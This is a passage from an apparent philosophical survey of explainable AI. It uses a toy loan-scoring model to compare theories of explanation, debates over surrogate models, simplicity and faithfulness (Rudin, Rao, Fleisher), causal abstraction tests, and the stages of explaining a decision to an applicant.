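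Hempel's inductive-statistical theory covers events that the premises make probable but not certain. A broker who has never seen the formula might know that banks refuse nine in ten applicants with high debt. On this theory, that statistic and the fact that this applicant has high debt explain the refusal, because they make it 90% likely. The theory also allows irrelevant facts to count as explanations. Suppose this bank refuses four in five applicants overall, and people with long credit histories are no different from the rest in their income or debt. Then the bank also refuses four in five applicants with long histories. The theory would accept a long history as an explanation for a refusal because the statistic makes the refusal likely, although a long history only ever raises a score.

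In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical theory, from the 1980s, an explanation describes physical causes instead of giving an argument. It traces causal processes and the interactions in which they change one another. A causal process, such as a sound wave, carries its structure continuously through space and time. An explanation of the bank's refusal would start with the applicant's answers entering the computer as electrical signals. These signals interact with circuits that hold the stored weights, other circuits compare the resulting total with 70, and the outcome makes a printer produce the refusal letter.

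New mechanist theories explain a phenomenon by describing the entities and activities that regularly produce it, without gaps from a starting condition to a finishing one. Biologists explain how a cell makes a protein this way. The loan model's entities are its three inputs, its single internal unit and its output. The unit adds *A* and *B*, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. For this applicant it gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the output receives none of the 30 points for combining a steady income with low debt. The output adds the remaining points, compares the total of 60 with the required 70, and refuses the loan. A description of the chip would also be a mechanistic explanation, but Erasmus and colleagues suggest stopping at the network's units unless something about the hardware makes a difference.

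None of these theories singles out debt as the fact the applicant should hear. In the deduction, the long credit history and the high debt are premises of equal standing. Singling out debt requires comparing the refusal with an alternative, such as approval. James Woodward's theory is better suited to this, because it holds that explanations show how the outcome would change if the facts were different. Erasmus and colleagues set his theory aside because it includes pragmatic elements, such as how satisfying an explanation is.

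### Can a system be too complex to explain?

Erasmus and colleagues use an 18-layer neural network to argue that all four theories work for systems much larger than the loan model. The network sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in clinical use it agreed with experts on 90% of classifications into four categories. A deductive explanation of one classification would list every weight, every connection and every number in the image, and add the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The list would be unreadable, but the classification would follow from it just as 60 follows from the loan formula.

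Erasmus and colleagues defend an "indefeasibility thesis", which holds that making an explanation more complex doesn't make the phenomenon any less explainable. If a conclusion follows from a law, it also follows from a hundred detailed laws that together imply that law. A mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. The argument works less well for statistical explanations, where an extra fact can make the outcome less probable. They say that this makes the explanation less successful without making the outcome less explainable, but they also say that facts which make an outcome improbable can't explain it. Still, this problem comes from the content of the new fact, not from the added complexity.

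On this view, a more accurate AI system may be harder to understand, but it is no less explainable, contrary to what engineers say. Erasmus and colleagues therefore see much of explainable AI as turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand.

Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever causes or states produced an output, known or unknown, because every output has some. Erasmus and colleagues don't want this reading either, since people who ask for explainable AI want an account, not just an assurance that causes exist. Páez thinks the thesis is false if it means that someone can always give a true account of how a network reached its output.

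Páez argues that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would give equally accurate predictions. This may well stop an outsider from working out the weights from the model's behaviour, but the developers can read them in the file. Páez also argues that people can't make sense of how a nonlinear network's inputs relate to its output, because the effect of each input depends on the others. The loan model is nonlinear in this way, since the value of low debt depends on income, yet people can explain its decisions. In a large network, such dependence does make an account hard to understand, as Erasmus and colleagues accept.

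Páez's argument about laws is stronger. Hempel required laws to be general, and he excluded statements that only summarise a finite set of particular facts. Páez considers a list of weights to be such a summary, made for a single purpose. The loan formula seems to be a borderline case. Like a law, it applies to people who have never asked the bank for money, and it implies that our applicant would have scored 90 with low debt. But the bank could change the formula at any time, whereas nobody can change the law of gravity.

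Páez is also right about the statistical theory. Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain why a network is accurate in general, which doesn't explain any particular classification. Páez also objects to the two causal theories, arguing that a network is a mathematical object and that describing signals as passing between its units is only an analogy. The computer running the network is physical, but Páez sees no way to match its electronics to the mathematical operations. This claim is too strong, because engineers design chips so that particular physical states stand for particular numbers, although an explanation in terms of voltages would help almost nobody.

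Yunus Prasetya also argued that the thesis fails under the unificationist theory, in which explaining means giving a single account of many different phenomena. Erasmus and Brunet have replied, but Páez says their reply depends on the disputed deductive explanations. Boge and Mosig, in *Put it to the Test*, also call the deductive explanation of a network "very sketchy" and unlike what actual explanation methods provide.

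On balance, Erasmus and colleagues are right that complexity alone doesn't stop an output from following from the weights and the input. But this gives people very little of what they wanted from explainable AI, because a bank could meet this standard of explanation by sending each refused applicant a file containing the model's billion weights and the applicant's own data.

Páez would call the goal "understandable AI" instead of "explainable AI". A method would then count as successful if it helped people understand a system, and people would show their understanding by what they could do with it, such as predict the effect of a change, repair the system or even game it. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that tested people this way, by having them identify the decisive factor in a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations.

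This lets researchers check whether a method works, but it doesn't remove the problem of definition, because philosophers disagree about understanding too. There is also a practical reason to keep both words. A bank can give an applicant an explanation but can't make the applicant understand it, so a law that puts a duty on the bank needs a word for what the bank must provide.

### A complete record and a replaceable object

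AI systems are unusual things to explain, whichever theory of explanation one prefers. Biologists have to discover the parts a cell uses to make a protein, whereas anyone with a neural network's file already has a complete list of its parts and can rerun a calculation as often as they like with one number changed. Erasmus and colleagues add that artificial networks are in some ways simpler than biological neurons, because they involve no chemistry. In most sciences, a complete and repeatable record of a process would be close to an explanation. With a large network, researchers who have that record still need to find a shorter description that people can use, which is much of the work.

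The record also allows tests that are impossible with a human decision-maker. A researcher can quickly rerun a loan model on the same application with lower debt. Running the same test on a loan officer would require restoring the officer's state of mind at the time of the original decision.

People can also rebuild an AI system to make it easier to explain, which astronomers can't do with a planet. The bank could replace its formula with the rule "approve anyone who has both a steady income and low debt", which gives the same decisions without using points or credit history. Páez describes a more realistic case from 2015, in which Letham and colleagues built short lists of if-then rules to predict the risk of stroke. The lists were about as complex as the scoring systems that doctors already use. They performed about as well as one standard machine learning method and not much worse than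 two others.

Replacing a model doesn't explain the old one, though. If the new model sometimes disagrees with the old one, an explanation of a past refusal based on the new model may be false. Even the bank's new rule, which always agrees with the old model, doesn't show that some refused applicants scored 60 and others 20. An auditor checking the scores would need that information, but an applicant who only wants to know how to get a loan wouldn't.

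### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The loan formula shows that high debt lowered our applicant's score by 30 points. It doesn't show whether people with high debt are less likely to repay, or why, since the bank might have copied the number from a competitor. Räz distinguishes understanding a model from understanding something with a model. The thing being explained is the model itself, its predictions or its training in the first case, and the data or the part of the world it came from in the second.

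The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity that bear on this difference. How-opacity concerns how a model works, including how training changes it, while what-opacity concerns what the model has learned from the data. Boge and Mosig point out that a model can have one kind of opacity without the other.

Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its customers' payment records, and the network predicts missed repayments better than the bank's analysts. Engineers could follow every change to the weights during training and every step of a prediction, and still not realise that the network relies on how late in the month people pay their rent. The network would then have low how-opacity but high what-opacity. The analysts could instead remove the dates of rent payments from the records and train the network again. If its predictions were no better than guesses, they would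 have good evidence of what the original network had relied on, without looking at any weights. If the predictions got only slightly worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because the dates of other payments might carry much the same information.

Gim argues in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* that many existing methods mainly make the computation more visible and leave much of what the network has learned unresolved. This matters especially to scientists, who often want to learn about the world from a model that predicts it well. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes the usual worry that scientists can hardly use a model to understand a phenomenon if they don't understand the model. The philosopher Emily Sullivan disagrees. She thinks a model can provide this understanding without being simple or transparent, and that a lack of evidence connecting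 the model to the phenomenon is what limits it.

Boge and Mosig answer that what-opacity can break this connection. Their point seems right for the payment records, since nobody would think to collect evidence about rent dates without knowing that the network used them. But finding out what the network learned would not be enough either, because late rent may only be a sign of money trouble that has some other cause. In that case, a customer who started paying rent earlier in the month would get a better prediction from the network without becoming any more likely to repay a loan.

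## Whether an explanation of a model can be both simple and correct

People want explanations that are simpler than the model, but a simpler account may have to be partly false. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "Explanations must be wrong." Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model, which is a simpler model fitted to imitate a black-box model. If the surrogate matched the black box completely, people could use it instead, so a surrogate that they keep alongside the black box must differ from it somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and people who receive an explanation usually can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

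Even a surrogate that always agrees with a model can mislead people about how the model works, because it can predict the model's outputs from information the model never receives. COMPAS is a commercial tool that the US justice system uses in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all and may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

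Rao (2025) turned the argument about simplicity into a theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao measures the complexity of a function *f* by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*f*), which is the length of the shortest computer program that computes *f*. Suppose an explanation *g* is simpler than the model *f*, so that *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*). If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *K*(*f*) could not be larger than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption. So *g* and *f* must differ on at least one input.

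The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to. *K*(*f*) measures the complexity of the function, not of the network that computes it. A ten-line program might compute the same function as a network with a billion weights, and it would then be an exact explanation of the network's outputs. The theorem also doesn't show how often a simpler explanation is wrong, which might be once in a trillion inputs. Most importantly, Rao defines an explanation as a function that gives an output for every input, so the theorem doesn't apply to partial explanations such as "With low debt, you would have got the loan."

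Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. That may be true if regulators want a readable copy of the whole model, but the EU's highest court asked only for an account of how a person's data affected one decision.

### One exact rule and two rivals

The loan model has few enough inputs to compare some short rules with all eight of its decisions.

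| Rule | Decisions matched | Applicants it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is steady and debt is low | 8 of 8 | None |
| Approve if debt is low | 6 of 8 | Low debt, unsteady income |
| Approve if income is steady | 6 of 8 | Steady income, high debt |
| Refuse everyone | 6 of 8 | Steady income, low debt |

The rule that requires both a steady income and low debt is simpler than the formula and exactly right about the decisions, but it can't explain the scores because it leaves out credit history. Whether the rule is fully correct therefore depends on whether we want to explain the decisions or the scores. Rudin overlooks this choice by treating the model as a single thing that an explanation either copies or gets wrong.

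Rudin could answer that the bank should replace the formula with the rule, but the bank might also use the scores to set interest rates.

The rules "approve if debt is low" and "approve if income is steady" each match six of the eight decisions, but they lead to different decisions for half of the applicants. A successful applicant would also get a different reason for the approval depending on which rule was used. Refusing everyone matches six decisions too, so a 75% match may not show any insight into the model.

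Match rates also depend on who applies, even when the rules and the model stay the same. Suppose that nine in ten applicants have a steady income and that half have low debt, whether or not their income is steady. Then "approve if debt is low" matches the model for 95% of applicants, while "approve if income is steady" matches it for only 55%.

Limiting the cases a short rule covers can make it exact. The rule "approve if debt is low", for example, matches every decision about people with a steady income. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes a three-way trade-off between an approximation's simplicity, the range of cases it covers and its accuracy over that range. The danger is that people given the rule don't know which cases it covers. An applicant with a steady income can safely act on it, but one with an unsteady income could follow it, pay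 off their debts and be refused again.

### Why short exact rules may be rare

Large networks may not have exact rules this short, and if one did, the rule would be hard to recognise. An analyst can check a rule for the loan model against all eight possible applicants. With 300 yes-or-no facts, there would be more possible applicants than atoms in the observable universe, so the analyst would have to test a sample and hope that the rule held for the rest.

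There are also far more possible models than short descriptions. If a bank records twenty yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are about a million kinds of applicant. The bank could approve or refuse each kind, so the number of possible policies is 2 to the power of about a million. Fewer than 2^(*k* + 1) programs are at most *k* bits long, so very few of these policies can have a description much shorter than a full list of decisions.

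Rao proves something similar about approximate explanations. For a yes-or-no function picked at random, any explanation far shorter than the full list of outputs will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao states this even for explanations nearly as long as the list, which is too strong. A program that stored three quarters of the list and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth of inputs.

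For smooth numerical functions, Rao divides the range of each input into steps and records one output for each combination. With ten steps per input, three inputs have 1,000 combinations and twenty have 10<sup>20</sup>. A particular network may have a much shorter description, because this method uses only the function's smoothness.

Trained networks work on new cases because they learned regularities in training, and these regularities allow a shorter description than a random function would need. It is hard to say how short, because no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description. Even a short description might not help people if it is about things they have no names for, such as patterns in the brightness of individual pixels.

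### Replacing the model or verifying it

Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, and argues that this need not reduce accuracy. To predict new arrests, COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information about each person. A list of three if-then rules predicts them equally well using only age and the number of past crimes. Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers improved performance much more by reading the models, finding problems in the data and correcting them.

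Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, interviewed Rudin about the subject eight years after the original paper. Rudin held the same position, now with more mathematics to support it. She said the data for loan decisions, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support a complex model, and she and her collaborators have proved under very general conditions that simple models do as well on noisy data. Noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, so many different models fit about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film. Some of these models are likely to be simple, and a variable can be important in one and unimportant in another. Different rules can also fit equally well when people fit them to a model instead of to data, as the two tied loan rules show.

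Rudin's advice to banks and courts is convincing even without the claim that explanations must be wrong. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, there is little reason to use a black box, however good its explanations are. The advice is less useful where no such model exists. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she thinks researchers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Nobody has built a system that matches a large language model's abilities and whose decision logic people can follow directly.

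Afroogh and colleagues go further and would stop using post hoc explanations of complex systems to win users' trust, though they accept that the same tools can help with debugging. They propose four programmes instead:

- interactive AI, in which qualified experts test and certify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes
- AI epistemology, which would give the field scientific foundations
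- user-sensible AI, which adapts systems to particular groups of users
- model-centred interpretability, which analyses a model without making claims about the world

Part of their case depends on definitions. In their glossary, if a second model is completely faithful to the original, the original was interpretable and needed no explanation. By this definition, a post hoc method can never fully succeed. If an analyst tested all eight applications on a sealed loan model and found the exact rule, this would only show that the model was not a black box.

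Verification is useful, but it can't fully replace explanation. A hospital can check a predicted tumour against a biopsy. A bank can check whether the people it lent to repaid, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have. And even if experts have certified the model, a refused applicant still doesn't know what to change to get a loan.

### Truth and useful falsehoods

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) starts from the common view that an explanation has to be true. Without this requirement, which philosophers call factivity, Ptolemy's theory that the planets circle the Earth would count as an explanation of their movements. Páez then argues that people cannot learn the truth about black-box models, because knowing a network's general structure doesn't explain a particular decision, training is partly random, and nobody can trace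 the network's failures to particular paths through its hidden layers. He concludes that people should aim to understand these models, since understanding, unlike explanation, can rest on partly false representations.

This argument requires an explanation to be more than true. "With low debt, you would have been approved" leaves out nearly everything about the loan model, but it is true, and anyone who can submit a second application can confirm it. People can test such statements about a network of any size. Randomness in training doesn't prevent this, because a finished classifier normally gives the same output for the same input. Páez's argument is stronger when applied to surrogate models, which are false wherever they disagree with the original.

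In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) also defends surrogates. He agrees with critics that a surrogate computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives different outputs, but he denies that it therefore gives people little understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The theory behind the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas, treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. Real molecules do attract one another, but students who learn the law still understand gases better.

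Fleisher's main example of a surrogate is LIME. It makes many small changes to an input and records the black-box model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to those outputs, prioritizing the cases closest to the original input. In one well-known case, LIME revealed that an image classifier was using snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies.

Fleisher considers a false assumption more likely to be a useful idealisation than a mistake if it makes the model simple enough to understand, marks some factors as unimportant, or removes real influences so people can focus on a pattern they care about. He finds all three benefits in LIME. A simplified loan rule that ignores credit history has them too. It is wrong about scores, but it correctly treats credit history as making no difference to decisions.

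The comparison with the gas law is weaker in one respect. Physicists chose to ignore the attraction between molecules, and they know roughly when the law fails. Knoks and Raleigh point out in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation* that with a neural network, people don't know what the surrogate leaves out or when the omission will matter. If they knew, they would hardly need the surrogate. Knoks and Raleigh still agree with Fleisher that simplified models can in principle give some genuine understanding.

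Fleisher replies that scientists are often in the same position. They know the climate or the evolution of bats only through models, and they judge those models by their predictions and explanatory power. This is a fair reply, but it means that explanation tools must pass the same tests before we trust them. Fleisher concedes that many may not have done so yet, partly because different methods often disagree about the same output. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers rarely test simplified models properly or find where they fail. An engineer who knows those limits can use such a model to answer many "what if" questions, but a lay user may think it describes how the whole system works.

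### Are short reasons good enough?

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends incomplete explanations by comparing machines with people. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the main considerations behind the vote, not what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks machines that take over human decisions should normally face the same standard. To judge whether a decision was justified, people often need only a brief explanation that lets them predict the system's decisions much better than chance, even if it is incomplete or doesn't describe the actual computation. For example, someone who learns that a classifier called a husky a wolf because of the snow knows enough to reject the classification.

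Zerilli applies this standard to Rudin's example of race. An explanation that cites race, when the model really uses age and criminal history, is "in some measure misleading", but Zerilli considers it valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. This seems too generous, because a prisoner who wants to contest a score needs to know whether to object to the use of race or to the use of old convictions. Prediction is also a weak test, because a rule that refuses every applicant does better than a coin toss, as does each of the tied loan rules.

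He does accept that some situations call for deeper explanations, such as malfunctions and puzzling correlations. For example, a medical system found that pneumonia patients with asthma recovered better than others. The likely reason was that hospitals treated them more aggressively. A complete account of the system would not have revealed this, because the reason lay in the hospitals' practices.

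### Testing what a simplified account leaves out

Checking whether a simplified account gets the causes right is a better test than prediction alone. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical theory of when it does. The researcher writes the account as a causal model with a few variables and matches each variable to some part of the network, then makes corresponding changes to both and compares the results. The account is an exact abstraction of the network if the results always agree, and an approximate one if they usually do.

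The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the network on one input but sets an internal part to the value it would have had for another input. The loan model's single internal unit outputs 1 for applicants with both a steady income and low debt, and 0 for everyone else. A natural account is that this unit tests for both conditions and the bank approves the loan whenever the unit outputs 1.

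The account passes some tests but fails others. The applicant with a steady income, high debt and a long credit history scores 60. If the researcher forces the unit's output from 0 to 1, the score rises to 90 and the model approves, as the account predicts. The account also predicts approval after the same intervention for an applicant with an unsteady income, high debt and a long credit history. But that applicant's score rises only from 30 to 60, and the model refuses.

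Each of the eight applicants can be given the unit's value from any of the eight, including their own, which makes 64 cases. The account is right in 56 of them, or 87.5%. It fails in the other eight because income also affects the score directly. In a slightly longer account, the bank approves if the check succeeds and the applicant's income is steady. The extra condition is redundant for real applicants, since the check already requires a steady income, but it matters under intervention. The longer account is right in all 64 cases.

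*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this kind of percentage to measure how closely an account approximates a network. Like much of the literature, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) holds that a faithful interpretation should reflect a model's internal process as well as match its behaviour, and the test applies this requirement. The shorter account matches all eight decisions but misdescribes the process. The longer one still leaves out credit history, but it describes exactly how the unit and the applicant's income affect the decision, so an account can be incomplete without being false.

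This approach works on at least some larger models. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers matched simple true-or-false variables to representations inside the language model Alpaca, and that the match held when they varied the inputs and context. Such a result supports an account of only the behaviour they tested, and researchers have to propose the account before they can test it. Still, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can test an account of a network more strictly than an account of an economy or the weather, because they can measure and change every number in the network.

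### Is there a correct answer to aim at?

All of this assumes that an explanation has something to get right, which Karimi argues is the true causal model of whatever people are asking about. He uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework of structural causal models, which have four parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | Exogenous variables, which come from outside the model | The applicant's income, debt and credit history |
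| **V** | Endogenous variables, whose values the model determines | The unit's output, the score and the decision |
| **F** | Equations that give each endogenous variable from its causes | The unit's rule, the formula and the cut-off of 70 |
| *P*(**U**) | How probable each combination of outside factors is | The share of applicants of each of the eight kinds |

Such a model can answer three types of question. The first is about patterns in the data, such as how many applicants with a long credit history get loans. The second is about the effect of an intervention, such as setting everyone's debt to low. The third is counterfactual, and asks what would have happened to a particular applicant if one thing had been different. To answer it, one works out the outside factors from what did happen, changes that one thing and recalculates.

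Karimi gives two theorems about his six questions concerning data, models and decisions. The sufficiency theorem states that anyone with full access to the true causal model can answer all six accurately and completely. It assumes that there is a unique true model, that no variable causes itself through a loop, that there are no unmeasured common causes, and that the outside factors are well defined. The necessity theorem states that a model that differs from the true one in at least one equation or in the probabilities cannot be used to answer all six accurately and completely. This theorem also assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the questions.

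Both results follow almost directly from how Karimi sets up the problem. He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches what the true causal model predicts, so it is unsurprising that the true model is sufficient. The sufficiency proof also shows that a structural causal model determines answers of all three types, which a table of correlations would not. The necessity theorem follows even more directly, because its extra assumption guarantees that a different model gives a different answer to at least one question, and that answer is wrong by definition.

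Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor for a given problem, which researchers rarely have but always try to approach. The comparison only partly helps, because the Bayes classifier is best by an independent standard, making the fewest errors, whereas Karimi's ideal answers are correct by definition. The theorems therefore can't persuade someone who defines a good explanation differently, for example as one that helps its recipient.

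They also do not show that everyone who wants an explanation needs the true model. Suppose an analyst mistakenly believes that a long credit history adds 5 points instead of 10. The analyst's formula still gives the right decision for all eight applicants and correctly predicts how any change in their circumstances would change the decision. It gives wrong answers only to questions about scores. The necessity theorem implies that a false model gets some question wrong, but a refused applicant may never ask that question.

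The true model may also satisfy no one. Engineers who have a network's file already have its exact causal model, including every weight, so by Karimi's definition they can answer questions about its workings accurately and completely. Karimi recognises that this isn't understanding, recommends causal abstraction as a remedy, and accepts that no single choice of variables suits everyone.

Karimi's case for causal models is strongest where an explanation includes advice about the world. A counterfactual explanation might tell an applicant that more education would have got them the loan. But earning a degree takes years and may change the applicant's salary, so they will differ in more than education when they reapply. Karimi wants explainers to account for such effects, and admits that the necessary causal knowledge is hard to get, because several causal models can fit the same data and an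 unmeasured common cause can make two unrelated things look connected. A bank can find out exactly what its model would do with a different application. To advise an applicant about going back to university, it would also need information that isn't in the model's file about how a degree affects people's income and debts.

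## The processes involved in explaining an AI system

Even when a bank has a correct account of its loan model, explaining a refusal to an applicant takes several steps. Someone has to ask a question, and someone has to find the relevant facts, choose which ones to report and put them into words. The applicant then has to understand the answer and use it. Researchers divide this process differently, so two papers about "explanation" can be about quite different activities.

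### Where researchers draw the lines

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo observed that explanation is both a process and a product. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) is a review of what AI researchers can learn from philosophy and psychology. In it, Miller argues that explanation involves two processes as well as the product. In the cognitive process, the explainer works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them. The resulting explanation is the product. In the social process, the explainer passes this knowledge on, usually through interaction, so that the recipient has enough information to understand the causes. Social scientists call the search for causes attribution, and Miller stresses that it is only part of explaining.

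Miller's cognitive process comes from research on how people explain things. People notice something surprising, think of possible causes, judge how plausible each one is and choose the best. It makes sense to treat this as a single process because the same person finds the causes and chooses among them. With an AI system, a program often finds the possible causes, and a person or another program chooses among them. An analyst who can rerun the model can also test which changes make a difference, and so doesn't have to settle for the most plausible cause.

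*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) still builds on Miller's two processes and lets the recipient decide whether an explanation is sound or sufficient. This seems right only for sufficiency. Applicants know whether a letter answers their question, but they can't tell from the letter whether the answer is true of the model.

Saeed and Omlin summarise how research on explainable robots and software agents divides explanation into three phases. Generation produces an account of why the agent acted as it did, communication determines what content people will receive and in what form, and reception concerns how well they understand it. Generation and communication overlap, since generation includes identifying the relevant elements and communication also involves decisions about content.

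Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, call the third phase comprehension and add a fourth, optimisation. During comprehension, recipients compare the explanation with what they expected, fit it into their understanding of the world and take it into account when they act. During optimisation, the system compares performance before and after the explanation, then adjusts how it generates and presents the next one. This helps only if the system measures the right thing. For example, a bank that tuned its refusal letters to reduce complaints might make them more soothing without making them more accurate.

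*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) divides the process into just two stages, explanation and interpretation. Explanation describes facts in a way that helps people understand something about them, and the facts are the numbers and equations that make up the model. Interpretation then gives the description a meaning. For the loan model, the description might be that changing *B* from 0 to 1 raises the output from 60 to 90, and the interpretation might be that the applicant was refused the loan because of high debt. The paper recommends automated tests mainly for the description and tests with people for the interpretation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) adopts this vocabulary for its review of 362 publications on automated tests.

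Zhong uses "interpret" and "explain" almost the opposite way from Palacio and colleagues. An analyst first interprets evidence from the data, the model and its outputs, with extra post hoc analysis if necessary. The analyst then explains by choosing some of this evidence and presenting it to a recipient, who interprets it in turn. Palacio and colleagues would therefore call a list of numbers from a feature attribution method the result of an explanation, while Zhong would call it only candidate evidence. This difference in terminology can mislead readers, because a method that "produces explanations" in Palacio and colleagues' sense may have produced nothing that a loan applicant could use.

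### Six processes and one refusal

Two processes are worth separating if one can fail when the other succeeds. Extraction (finding information about the system) differs from selection, because a bank can find out everything relevant and then report the wrong part. Selection differs from communication, because the bank can pick the right fact but word it incomprehensibly. Understanding differs from use, because an applicant may know exactly what to change but be unable to afford it. Posing the question is also a process, although most of the schemes take the question as given, because even an excellent answer doesn't help if the question was wrong. The list omits optimisation, which compares many explanations and isn't a step in giving any one of them.

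| Process | Miller | Saeed and Omlin | Sado and colleagues | Palacio and colleagues | Zhong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | Taken as given | Taken as given | Generation (deciding when to explain) | Taken as given | Taken as given |
| Extraction | Cognitive process | Generation | Generation | Explanation | Interpretation by the analyst |
| Selection | Cognitive process | Generation and communication | Generation | Explanation | Explanation |
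| Communication | Social process | Communication | Communication | Interpretation | Explanation |
| Understanding | Social process | Reception | Comprehension | Interpretation | Interpretation by the recipient |
| Use | Outside the scheme | Partly reception | Comprehension, then optimisation | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme |

The fit is rough in places. For example, Palacio and colleagues use "interpretation" to cover both working out what a chart means and agreeing on what its colours stand for, which is part of communication.

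The applicant in the earlier example had a steady income, high debt and a long credit history, and scored 60 but needed 70. If everything goes well, the six processes might run as follows.

| Process | What goes in | Who or what does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | The refusal and the applicant's reason for asking | The applicant, perhaps with help from the bank | "Why was I refused, and what would have got me the loan?" |
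| Extraction | The question, the application and access to the model | An analyst or a program | Explanatory information: a score of 60, which would be 90 with low debt, 50 with a short credit history and 30 without a steady income |
| Selection | The question, these findings and what the bank knows about the applicant | A loan officer or a program | The finding about low debt |
| Communication | The selected finding | A loan officer or a chatbot | "With low debt, you would have got the loan." |
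| Understanding | The sentence and what the applicant already knows | The applicant | A correct belief that debt made the difference |
| Use | That belief, and the applicant's money and options | The applicant | A plan to pay off the debt and apply again |

An explanation can fail before anyone examines the model if the question is misunderstood. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of a debt the applicant has already repaid. The applicant asks "Why was I refused?" to find out which debt figure the bank used. If the bank treats the question as a request for advice, it will reply, correctly, that lower debt would help, but it will leave the outdated figure uncorrected.

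In extraction, an analyst may find something that is true of applicants in general but wrong for this one. If only a fifth of applicants have a steady income, low debt adds an average of 6 points. An analyst who added this average to the applicant's score of 60 would get 66 and wrongly conclude that paying off the debt would not be enough. Paying it off would bring the score to 90.

Selection fails if the bank chooses to tell an applicant with a steady income that it never lends to people without one, which is true but doesn't explain the refusal. Communication fails if the letter attributes the refusal to "an inactive income–debt interaction term", which is accurate but meaningless to most people.

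An applicant might misunderstand even a clear letter, reading "you would have got the loan" as a promise about the next application, although the bank may have changed its formula by then. Finally, an applicant who understands the letter may be unable to pay off the debt, or may have no one to appeal to if the bank's figures are wrong.

### What later steps cannot repair

Each process limits what the later ones can achieve. The question determines which facts are relevant. If the applicant asks why they scored 60 when a sister with the same income and debt scored 50, the answer is their long credit history, and their debt is irrelevant. Extraction then determines which explanations are available. In the formal model of two software agents in *Providing personalized Explanations* (2023), the explainer can select only from explanations that it is aware of and can itself justify. It should prefer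 the one with the most steps that the recipient can also justify. On its own, this preference would favor bank letters padded with things the applicant already knew.

Careful selection or writing cannot restore what extraction missed. The analyst in the table has four results: the actual score and the scores after each of three single changes. Now suppose that a second bank uses the formula

score = 20 + 30*A* + 10*C* + 30*B*

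so that low debt earns 30 points for everyone. The same four applications would get exactly the same scores there: 60, 90, 50 and 30. But for someone without a steady income, low debt adds nothing at the first bank and 30 points at the second. Nobody who has only the four results can tell which formula produced them.

Information theory has a general form of this point, the data processing inequality. If the letter depends on the model only through the findings, then

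*I*(model; letter) ≤ *I*(model; findings)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Selection and rewording can keep or lose information about the model, but they cannot add any.

The inequality concerns the amount of information, not its usefulness, and applies only when the writer has no other source. A writer who knows how this bank treats people with unsteady incomes could fill the gap in the four results, but the letter would then depend on that knowledge as well as the tests.

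Errors in an explanation can be as hard to repair as gaps, because recipients often can't tell where the errors arose. Dembinsky and colleagues discuss heatmaps, which use colour to mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. If a heatmap highlights something irrelevant, either the model relies on the wrong thing or the method that drew the map is faulty. A faulty method can also produce a sensible-looking map for a flawed model. Similarly, an applicant whose letter cited an overly long credit history as the problem couldn't tell whether the bank had a strange model or a broken explanation tool.

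Zhong proposes recording each claim with its source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it rests on, its assumptions and its limitations. Whoever writes the final account may select and reword recorded claims but may not add unrecorded ones. The bank's letter could mention debt, but it couldn't add that people with high debt often fail to repay unless someone had recorded evidence for that. The record can't restore lost information, but it shows an auditor where to look for the error.

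### Where a follow-up question sends the work

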